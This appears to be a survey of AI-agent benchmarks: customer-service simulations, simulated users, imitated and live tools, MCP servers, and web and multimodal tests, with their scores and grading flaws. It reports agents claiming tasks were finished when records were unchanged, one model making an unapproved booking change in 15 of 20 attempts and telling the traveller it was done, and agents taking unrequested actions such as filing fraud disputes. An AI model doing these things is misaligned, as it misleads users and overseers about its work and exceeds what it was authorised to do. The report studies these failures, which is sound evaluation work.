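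Barres, Dong and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also ran a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself. Having to work through a customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. When working through a customer, both models failed nearly all tasks that needed more than seven actions. The researchers attribute the drop to communication and coordination, but the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the success criteria, which it otherwise had to work out in conversation.

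In March 2026 Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which adds a banking domain and voice calls. The text version has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) created the banking domain because most earlier benchmarks had tested document search and tool use separately. The bank's 698 documents contain product details, internal procedures and tools that are missing from the agent's tool list. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests interact, so an agent that handles them in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong final state.

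Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that a banking task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when agents received the relevant documents directly, the best result was about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks in a single attempt and 20.6% in all four of four attempts. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since.

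The table shows single-attempt success by domain. The 2024 figures come from Yao and colleagues, the 2025 figures from *τ²-Bench* and the 2026 figures from Sierra.

| Domain | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Leading models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61% | 74% | Routinely above 80% |
| Airline | 35% | 56% | Routinely above 80% |
| Telecom | | 34% | Routinely above 80% |
| Banking | | | 37.4% (best model) |

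Part of the rise in the older domains may reflect corrections to faulty tasks. Even so, those domains now barely distinguish leading models from one another, while banking still does. Sierra also found that many models complete the expected actions in banking tasks but then take others that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. The database comparison counts these attempts as failures.

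*τ-Voice* keeps the same kind of task and the database check, but the agent hears the customer instead of reading text. Text agents without extra reasoning complete about 54% of tasks, according to Sierra. Voice agents complete 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio, which includes accents, background noise and interruptions. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't find the customer's account, and everything after that fails. The drop from clean to realistic audio is fairly direct evidence that perception causes failures, since the voice systems are the same in both conditions. The gap between text and voice is harder to interpret because the models differ. Text agents that reason before answering reach about 85%, so much of their lead over voice agents comes from reasoning.

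### ThinkingBox: attempts that only look finished

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) begins with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Agents also make changes they should not. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that it was done.

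ThinkingBox has 507 tasks at five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. For each attempt, the software starts new tool servers and fills them with the task's original records. It then collects the final records for the grader and shuts the servers down. This isolation matters for measuring reliability, because a booking left half changed in one attempt would otherwise change the task for the next.

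The quiet-room attempt passes only if the booking contains the request and the support ticket shows the right resolution. A language model also checks that the agent warned the guest that the room wasn't guaranteed. Only 30 tasks include such a check. The other 477 depend on the records alone, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes.

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every task 20 times. The table divides the 507 tasks by how often five of the models succeeded.

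| Model | Success in one attempt | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but they would suit different uses. Kimi-K3 can complete nearly every task but few of them reliably, so it would be useful where someone can check the result and start again. GPT-6 Astra's failures are more predictable, so a company could have a person handle the tasks the model always fails.

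The counts are also safer to compare than the published pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues say they estimated pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power, which gives GPT-5.4 30.6%. Microsoft reports 25.3%, the share of tasks that the model passed all 20 times.

To find out how often failed attempts look finished, Li and colleagues re-examined 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. In 84.9% of the failures, the agent ended normally, with a final message that contained the completion marker and asked no question. In 80.9%, it had also made a call that changes records. In 67.2%, the last tool response showed no error either.

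An attempt can end normally without the agent claiming success, as when an agent wrongly refuses a refund and closes the conversation. Still, a normal ending is a poor guide to success. Even if all 41,827 successful attempts ended normally, at most 38% of approvals would have been correct for a grader that trusted normal endings. Also requiring a record-changing call and no final error would raise this to at most 44%. These figures combine strong models with weak ones that failed most of their tasks, so trusting the ending would be less misleading with the best models.

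Of the failed attempts, 77.6% left a wrong value in the records, 43.3% made a change that the task didn't call for, and 25.4% omitted a required change. Many attempts had more than one of these problems. The weaker graders in this comparison had no reference answer. A text-only test that has one, such as BFCL, would catch some of the wrong values, but it would have more trouble with unwanted changes that an agent makes after the call being graded.

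### How far simulated customers resemble real ones

A simulated customer can distort an agent's score by breaking its instructions or by following them in a way no person would. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures the first problem by grading the customer separately from the agent. Some simulated customers reveal information too early, invent facts about their situation or end the conversation too soon. A customer who volunteers an account number has done part of the agent's work, but the final database doesn't show this.

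Annotators for *τ²-Bench* read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer. They found customer errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but errors that made success impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. The telecom customer probably did better because it could check the simulated phone, while the others had only written instructions.

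If the simulated customer's errors ruin 12% of retail conversations at random, even a perfect agent can succeed at most 88% of the time, and its pass^4 would be about 60%. Newer models may play the customer more accurately, but pass^k always measures the reliability of the agent and the simulated customer together.

Li and colleagues checked the simulated customer in ThinkingBox, played by GPT-5.4-mini. Two language models judged 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for contradictions or important unsupported claims. Two human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample and found no problem in 60 unflagged replies, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%. The judges flagged 0.4% of replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B but 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, although the customer model and its general instructions were the same. Human reviewers did not check the rates for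 individual agents, but such a large difference suggests that some agents' questions lead the customer to make things up, so using the same simulated customer for every agent doesn't guarantee equal conditions.

Two studies replaced the simulated customer with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 participants play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative and less varied than the people. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they adapted without objecting. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

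Unnatural conversation doesn't always distort the success rate, however. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. Rates for different groups of people differed by 8.1 percentage points on average. When GPT-4o played the customer, rates differed from those for people by 9.6 points, although its style of communication was among the least human. GPT-5.1 sounded more human, but the difference was 17.2 points. A benchmark designer who only wants accurate success rates should therefore choose a simulator by comparing outcomes, not by how natural it sounds. Neither the simulated customers nor the database check was a good substitute for people in judging the quality of service, because the simulators gave higher ratings than people did and the database result had little to do with how people rated the conversation.

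*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the customer can change an agent's score. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If developers test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point difference between the agents could therefore disappear.

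They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, and it was 45.2% with American participants. The averages are close, but the differences at individual difficulty levels were larger and partly cancelled out. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those it had passed three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

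Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how those tasks were selected. An agent may fail a task five times in a row only through bad luck, and it would then tend to do better in new runs even with the same simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing difficulty on the agent's average success across all their simulators. Both studies also paid participants to act out a script, and some failures may have occurred because participants misread it. Real customers know what they want, though they may explain it less clearly.

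The study by Seshadri and colleagues also shows how an average can hide differences between customers. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A benchmark that uses one simulated customer for every task cannot detect such a gap.

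## Large tool collections, live services and imitated tools

The simulated companies described so far run on code and databases that their designers built, often for a few dozen functions. An agent in everyday use may have hundreds of tools from different makers, and nobody can build working copies of them all. A benchmark with a large tool collection needs another way to answer the agent's calls.

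### What can stand behind an API

When an agent asks a calendar service for Tuesday's events, the reply can come from the live service, a store of its earlier responses, a private copy of the service with its own database, or a language model that generates a plausible reply from the documentation.

| Behind the API | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Highest, including outages and updates | Poor | Accounts, fees and usage limits | Mistakes have real effects |
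| Recorded responses | Real replies, but only to requests made before | Exact | Low after recording | Safe |
| Private copy | As good as its code; remembers changes | High, if the designer resets it between runs | High to build, low to run | Safe |
| Language model | Plausible replies, often wrong in detail | Varies, unless someone stores the replies | Low to set up, but every call uses a model | Safe |

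Recorded responses don't change when the agent acts. If the agent moves Ana's meeting to 3 pm and lists Tuesday's events again, a store that looks up replies by function and arguments returns the old list, with the meeting still at 11:00. Recordings therefore suit lookups better than tasks that change something. A private copy tracks changes, but *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that building a reliable one usually takes substantial manual effort.

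Environments also take time to run. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found from existing logs that the environment took up 34% of evaluation time in WebArena and 41% in τ²-bench. Their own benchmark, a set of planning puzzles such as filling the gaps in a course timetable, answers tool calls from static files. Removing all the environment time from a τ²-bench run would make it about 1.7 times as fast. However, much of that time probably goes to the language model that plays the customer, so faster tools alone would save less.

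Imitated tools let researchers test whether an agent will take harmful actions, such as emptying a bank account, without real consequences. In 2023 Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. A designer can describe a money-transfer function without writing the banking software behind it. The results depend on how accurate the imitation is. The test exaggerates the danger if the model produces a completed transfer that a real bank would have blocked, and a dangerous agent may look harmless if the model invents an error message.

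### ToolBench and its missing services

*ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, a benchmark that depends on live services. Its 16,464 functions, in 49 categories, come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs, according to *ToolOmni* (2026). ChatGPT wrote more than 126,000 instructions for them, some needing one tool and others several.

In early 2024 Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, called ToolBench's functions again, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. They also reran four of the original experiments and got lower scores in all of them. Some calls failed because they lacked authorisation or because ToolBench's local documentation contained errors, so Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, overstate the loss when they describe the other 55.6% of the APIs as no longer available. A lower score on ToolBench could be due to a worse agent or to more broken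 services.

The grader was unreliable too. GPT-3.5 first decided whether each task was solvable, and any task it judged unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent did. Guo and colleagues compared an agent that could not backtrack with one that could, on the same 200 tasks. In one pair of runs, GPT-3.5 judged 23 tasks unsolvable for the first agent and 68 for the second. The second agent had a pass rate of 50.5%, compared with 33.0% for the first, even though the grader judged only 17 of its answers to be solutions, compared with 19 for the first.

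StableToolBench uses a fixed set of 765 tasks, which three language models selected as solvable from 1,100 test tasks. When an agent calls a function, the software looks for a stored response to the same function and arguments. If there is none, it tries the live service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five recorded examples. The software stores the new response, whether live or generated. This makes later runs repeatable, but every later agent that makes the same call will also receive any reply that GPT-4 Turbo invented.

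The repair also seems to have made the benchmark a weaker test of recovery from failed calls. On StableToolBench in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 53.1% to 60.6% when it could go back and try other routes. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live and imitated layers with a model trained to imitate APIs, and GPT-4o then scored 32.0% working straight ahead and 30.9% when it could go back. The agents and graders differ between the two years, but the researchers think the advantage probably shrank because fewer calls failed.

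### How accurately models imitate tools

For that later version, Guo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,400 APIs. They compared it with GPT-4o working from the documentation, and had GPT-4o rate the imitated responses from 1 to 10. On successful calls to APIs that the trained model had never seen, its responses averaged 6.86, modestly higher than GPT-4o's 5.93. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without this training, did better than both, at 7.67. When the real API had returned an error, the trained model averaged 8.28 and GPT-4o 2.06.

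Errors in imitated responses matter because agents react to them. Guo and colleagues ran agents on 158 requests for which the real services still worked, then repeated the runs with imitated services. Scores with the trained imitator were close to those with the real services, but scores with GPT-4o as the imitator were much lower, so a benchmark that used GPT-4o this way would underestimate the agents.

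Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *MCP-Persona*. They took 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars, of which 25 had succeeded and 25 had failed. A language model imitating Lark from its documentation alone rejected 13 of the valid calls and accepted 8 of the invalid ones. It was right 58% of the time, hardly better than chance. An agent using this imitation would often see an error after a correct call.

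The researchers instead have a language model write a private copy of the service. Annotators first make valid calls to the real service, and a model alters them to produce invalid ones, for example by omitting a required field or supplying contradictory values. The researchers run all the calls on the live service. A language model then uses the responses to write a Python program that imitates the service and stores changes in a file. This copy correctly predicted whether a call would succeed or fail for 47 of the 50 calls. The sample is small and covers one app, but the method reduces the manual work of building private copies and needs the live service only during construction.

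Predicting a tool's reply is easier than predicting what the call changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of a simulated application, a tool call and the tool's source code. The models had to write the reply and list every change to the stored data. When a call changed nothing, they got the state right at least 99% of the time. On the 300 calls that did change something, they got the whole new state right 10% to 23% of the time. GLM-5 reproduced the exact reply on 81.7% of those 300 calls but the correct state on 21.3%, so an agent would often have received a correct reply while the simulated data was wrong.

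The models were right in 36% to 72% of cases when there was a single change, but none exceeded 4% when there were five. Even moving one meeting might change its start, its end, a "last modified" time and an activity log. Some of those values are impossible to predict, because the real tool reads them from a clock when it runs, and Liu and colleagues counted any mismatch as an error. They also switched off extended reasoning for this comparison. These error rates therefore overstate how often an imitation would mislead an agent, but they are a good reason not to use state-based grading when a language model keeps the state.

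Imitations may still be good enough for training. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) argues that an agent learning to use a weather tool needs to pass the right city and date and read the reply correctly, and that it matters less whether the reported weather is accurate. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses fixed rules in ordinary code to check each call's arguments and sometimes inject errors, a trained model to answer the valid calls, and a cache to store the replies. The rules handle the invalid calls, where Wang and colleagues found a documentation-only imitator unreliable.

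### Benchmarks built on MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it easier to assemble real tools, because an MCP server packages related functions in a standard form. For LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues began with 5,588 server configurations and removed those that required keys to outside services. They kept 70 servers with 527 tools and packaged them so that other researchers could run the same set. The 95 tasks include analysing spreadsheets, summarising news and looking up share prices. The tools stay fixed, but news and prices still change, as they do in tests on live websites.

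The right answer can change from day to day, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, grades the whole trajectory against a list of points that a successful attempt must cover. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 completed 70.53%, while most of the others scored between 30% and 50%. There are only 95 tasks, so the gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

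DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human graders on about 80% of the Claude attempts. In 45% of the disagreements that Mo and colleagues analysed, the grader accepted the agent's false assumption that it had finished the task or had access to some information. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because replacing the grader with Qwen2.5-72B barely changed the ranking or Claude Sonnet 4's score but lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's score from 44.2% to 31.6%.

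MCP-Persona uses the copies that Wang and colleagues built, because a public benchmark can't hand out people's private accounts. It has 173 tasks on 24 servers, 12 of them for personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, which alone has 14 tools. Language models grade intermediate steps and changes to stored records, and human graders agreed with the step verdicts 91.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average credit, 38.7%, but earned more than 80% of the credit on only 10.4% of tasks. The table gives the release scores of four models that appear in both benchmarks.

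| Model | LiveMCPBench: tasks completed | MCP-Persona: average credit | MCP-Persona: tasks with over 80% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 26.8% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading agents of late 2026 can do. In a later comparison on MCP-Persona, the newer open-weight models Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 earned 40.5% and 37.0% of the credit, close to GPT-5's 41.0%.

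Both benchmarks test whether an agent can chain services. In one MCP-Persona task, a user wants Zhao to host a review meeting. The agent knows Zhao's phone number, but the calendar function requires Lark's internal identifier for her, so the agent must first call a function that converts the number into the identifier. Weaker models often put the phone number in the identifier field or made up an identifier. A written-call test omits this step because its prompt supplies the identifier.

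### Finding a tool among hundreds

Five hundred tool descriptions take up a lot of a model's prompt, so agents in LiveMCPBench search for tools instead. The agent describes what it needs, and a search program compares the query with descriptions of the servers and of their tools. It ranks each tool by

$$\text{score} = (s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}}) \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}})$$

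where each $s$ measures how similar the query is to a description. A tool with a similarity of 0.5 on a server with 0.8 scores 0.32. It beats a tool with 0.7 on a server with 0.6, which scores 0.29, so a strong match on one level can make up for a weaker match on the other. The agent receives the five highest-ranked tools.

Nearly half of the two Claude models' failures occurred because the search missed a suitable tool despite a reasonable query. In one case, the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the search missed the right tool because its description used the phrase "extract audio tracks". When the search returned one tool instead of five, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 78.95% to 64.21%. Returning ten instead of five made no difference. These are failures of the harness as much as the model, and a better search program could raise every model's score, though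 models can also compensate by searching again. Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 2.7 tools per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used only one.

An agent that sees the whole catalogue doesn't have to search, but it has more ways to go wrong. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 454 business tasks from EnterpriseOps Gym. GPT-5 passed 26.0% of them when given only the tools that each task's annotations listed as necessary, and 30.2% when given the full cumulative catalogue. With the full catalogue, it used 75.8 million tokens instead of 27.2 million. The extra tools probably included useful lookups that the annotations had left out.

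Ke and colleagues also released the tools in stages, starting with the most common, and retested earlier tasks each time the catalogue grew. Performance on those tasks dropped by 12.1%, even though the model and the necessary tools stayed the same. This drop is relative, so a pass rate of 30% would become about 26%. The two results are compatible because one comparison starts with the bare minimum of tools and the other with a smaller catalogue that already has some spare tools. An agent may benefit from a few alternatives but do worse as more are added. Performance dropped more when the researchers enlarged a pool of specialist agents instead of tools. The paper gives a drop of 46.4%, while Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page gives 34.7% as the largest.

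Results from MCP-Persona are similarly mixed. When Wang and colleagues offered only the servers that a task needed, GPT-5's accuracy on the required steps rose from 29.3% to 46.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.7% to 11.8%. A text-only test can also include a long list of tools and record wrong choices, but it can't measure the benefit of extra tools, because an additional lookup helps only if it returns something.

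### When tools fail

Live services fail at unpredictable moments, so two agents rarely face the same failures. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding failures to a stable environment. Yang and colleagues randomly rejected 10% or 30% of the calls that Qwen3.5-122B made in their timetable puzzles. Its scores fell at both rates, and more at 30%. They tested only one model in one domain, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

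*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with seven models and ten groups of tasks from τ²-bench, its extensions and BFCL. Six kinds of failure, including timeouts and expired credentials, stop a call and return an error. Three others let the call run but make the reply incomplete, out of date or false. Some tasks also block one tool permanently, so the agent has to find another that does the same job.

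Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points. The one increase was on a set of only 50 tasks and is within the margin of error. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | τ²-bench retail, normal | With failures | BFCL multi-turn, normal | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% | 81.5% | 54.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% | 77.5% | 38.5% |
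| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 59.5% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% | 31.5% | 13.5% |

Under normal conditions, the retail scores of these models are within nine points of each other. With failures, they range from 15.8% to 56.1%, and GLM-4.7 drops from second place to fourth. A company choosing among the models by their normal retail scores would have had little idea how they cope with unreliable tools. The BFCL tasks separated the models well even without failures.

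The failure rate was deliberately severe. Each call had only a 60% chance of going through normally, so an attempt with six calls would avoid all random faults about 5% of the time. Few companies would accept a service this unreliable, and lower failure rates reduced performance less. Some of the lost performance is also easy to recover. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a summary, updated during the test, of which tools could replace one another and how often attempts had recovered from each kind of error. On 402 retail tasks with failures, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without further training. It scored 64.3% on the same tasks when nothing failed.

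Bench2Robust makes recovering from timeouts easier than it is in practice. When a call times out, the benchmark guarantees that the call has changed nothing, so the agent can safely retry it. The benchmark therefore can't test for duplicate meetings, which an agent could create by retrying after a real outage.

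## Tests on websites and with images

An API returns data in a form that a program can use directly, whereas a web page arranges the same data for people to look at. An agent on a website therefore has to read the page and work out which actions are available before it can act. A fact it needs may appear only in a photograph.

### Copies, recordings and live sites

In a browser environment, the harness gives the model each page as text or an image and carries out the model's actions, such as clicking a link or going back a page, in a real browser. The site can be a private copy, a set of recorded pages or the live original.

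WebArena tests agents on private copies of websites. Zhou and colleagues built its shop, forum and other sites from the open-source software behind many real ones, filled them with data from real sites, and added a map, a calculator and an English Wikipedia. The copies have none of the CAPTCHAs that live sites use to block bots, and their content changes only when an agent changes it. Grading programs can also check the sites' contents directly. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, a program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains "a car in NYC".

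Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list. In 2023, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks when its prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 77.78% to 44.44%.

Private copies of websites take a lot of work to build, so benchmarks usually have only a few sites and generate many tasks from templates. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) compares several such benchmarks. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. WorkArena, which tests office tasks in the commercial platform ServiceNow, turns 33 templates into 19,912 tasks, about 600 each, so an agent that has mastered one template may pass hundreds of tasks. WebArena-Pro has 300 individually written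 tasks across 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. It also restores the original data before every task, whereas changes in WebArena carry over from one task to the next.

Recording pages is an easier way to cover many sites. For *Mind2Web* (2023), people demonstrated about 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, and the benchmark stores snapshots of the pages. The agent predicts the next action, and the grader compares it with the one in the demonstration. The predicted actions are never run, so this is a text-only test even though the pages are real. The grader also marks some sensible actions as wrong. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that clicked on a text field before typing, as many people would, when the benchmark's correct answer was to type immediately. Agents also can't explore pages that the demonstrator never opened, because the benchmark has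 no snapshots of them.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Most agents tested in the paper completed only about 30% of the tasks. They had trouble with conditions on numbers and dates, explored too little and relied too heavily on keyword searches. Live sites, like live APIs, can change between runs. Researchers also can't check the result in a live shop's database, so a language model usually judges the attempt from its screenshots and actions. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, point out that this introduces grading errors. They designed their own live tasks around browsing, searching and comparing, because any purchase an agent completed would be real.

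| | Private copy | Recorded pages | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the agent's actions | Real within the copy | None | Real |
| Same test every time | Yes, if the designer resets it | Yes | No |
| Typical grader | Checks the site's data | Compares actions with a demonstration | A language model reads the attempt |
| Main cost | Building the sites | Valid alternatives count as errors | Changing pages, and no risky tasks |

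The choice of harness can affect the cost of a test more than its result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks for $246 with the SeeAct harness and 40.0% for $1,577 with Browser-Use. The difference of ten tasks could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 with SeeAct had the best result, 42.3%, for $171.

### What the agent sees of a page

An environment can present the same page to an agent in several forms.

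| Form | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Page source (HTML) | The code of the page, including parts that people don't see | Find the relevant lines in a long text |
| Accessibility tree | A compact list of elements with their names and roles, usually numbered | Choose an element from the list |
| Screenshot | A picture of the visible page | Recognise the element and aim at its position |
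| Numbered marks | A screenshot with a box and a number on every clickable element | Recognise the element and give its number |

Suppose the task is to buy a green polo shirt, and the colour appears only in the product photo. An agent given only the accessibility tree can find the right shirt only by luck. An agent given a plain screenshot can see the colour but may click on the neighbouring shirt. If the elements in the screenshot are numbered, the agent can select a shirt by its number, so the task tests recognition without testing precise clicking. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) used numbers instead of coordinates because many models at the time had no specific training in pointing to exact positions.

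How a page is shown also affects how much of it the agent has to explore. WebArena can show the whole page at once or only the part that fits in the window. In the second case, an agent that doesn't scroll may miss a button that the full accessibility tree would have listed.

### The same tasks with pictures and with descriptions

VisualWebArena can be used to measure how much images matter. Its 910 tasks, set on a shopping site, a forum and a classified ads site, all depend on visual information. A quarter also include an image in the request. In one of these, the user supplies a photo and asks the agent to add "something like what the man is wearing" to a wish list. To grade the task, a vision model checks whether the item on the list is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

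Koh and colleagues ran these tasks with four kinds of input. Some agents received only the accessibility tree, and some also received captions from a small model that described every image on the page. Others received the captions and a screenshot, with or without numbered marks. The GPT-4 results with screenshots come from the version that accepts images.

| Input | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
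| Accessibility tree | 7.25% | 2.20% |
| Accessibility tree and captions | 12.75% | 3.85% |
| Accessibility tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05% | 6.04% |
| Captions and screenshot with numbered marks | 16.37% | 5.71% |

GPT-4 gained 7.8 points from captions and a screenshot together, and 5.5 from captions alone. The numbered marks added 1.3 points, or about 12 tasks, and didn't help Gemini Pro, so their benefit is uncertain. The captioning model wasn't given the task, so it could leave out a necessary detail, such as the colour of a man's shirt. Captions that included such details might have closed more of the gap.

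People completed 88.7% of a sample of these tasks, far more than any agent. GPT-4 agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the pages as text, so difficulty interpreting images can't explain most of that difference. In 2023 and 2024, agents had trouble using websites whether or not the tasks involved images.

Kerboua and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and with sound and video. They used 79 tasks on a music site and a video site. Agents had either no access to the recordings or tools that transcribe speech and extract still frames. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the original audio and video as direct input. The table covers the 43 tasks that they judged impossible to solve from titles, other page data or thumbnails.

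| Model | No access | Transcripts and frames | Original audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.0% | 48.8% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 16.3% | |

Access to the recordings made a large difference to the results. Their format had little effect; Gemini solved 15 tasks with the original recordings and 13 with transcripts and frames. Opus solved six tasks without the recordings in any form, perhaps because it could guess the answers to some yes-or-no questions.

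Video frames are images, so the transcript is the only text substitute, and it may not contain the answer. One task asks whether a video about Zener diodes shows any soldering. The transcript never mentions it, but two of the ten frames that Qwen3.6-27B extracted show a soldering iron. Of the 20 audio tasks, Gemini solved one with transcripts and two with the audio itself, so these tasks are too few and too hard to show whether transcripts are an adequate substitute for sound.

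Adding an image to a task doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests this by giving a model a tool that enlarges part of a crowded picture. In control runs, the model can still call the tool, but it returns a black rectangle. Accuracy was higher with the real enlargements, so the gain came from what the images showed and not merely from calling the tool. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) cites an experiment that found the opposite. Replacing the images that tools returned with noise lowered performance by 0.52%, while corrupting the text lowered it by 13.09%. A benchmark needs a control like these to establish that a high score comes from perception.

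The information can also be impossible to find with a text search. In *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), text search on the web improved most models only slightly. Adding image search helped further, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less accurate because it used the image search incorrectly. The best model scored 47.6%.

### Questions about images and files

Many tests with images and files don't use a website's interface. GAIA, for example, contains questions that may require an agent to search the web or read a spreadsheet, a presentation or a PDF. The questions have three levels of difficulty. Only the final answer is scored, so an agent can pass by guessing, and the score doesn't show whether an agent that failed never found the right page or misread a number on it.

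GTA has 229 tasks with 252 images, including receipts, charts and screenshots. Each task requires two to eight steps with tools, according to *ReGRPO* (2026). *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) explains that GTA measures whether the answer is correct, whether the agent chose and used the tools accurately, and how often its code ran without errors. An early agent built on GPT-4 answered 46.59% of the tasks correctly. But *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) notes that GTA has only 14 tools and keeps no state, so a wrong call can't damage anything that a later call depends on.

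*TOBench* (2026) combines images and other media with tools that change files and records. Its 100 tasks cover customer service and creative work, and agents can use 324 tools on 27 MCP servers. An agent has to interpret the material, call the tools and check its output. The grader checks the results with code and also inspects the finished media. The best model in the paper, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0% of the tasks, compared with 94.0% for people. Some tasks require both perception and a long series of calls, so the total score can't show which of the two caused the gap.

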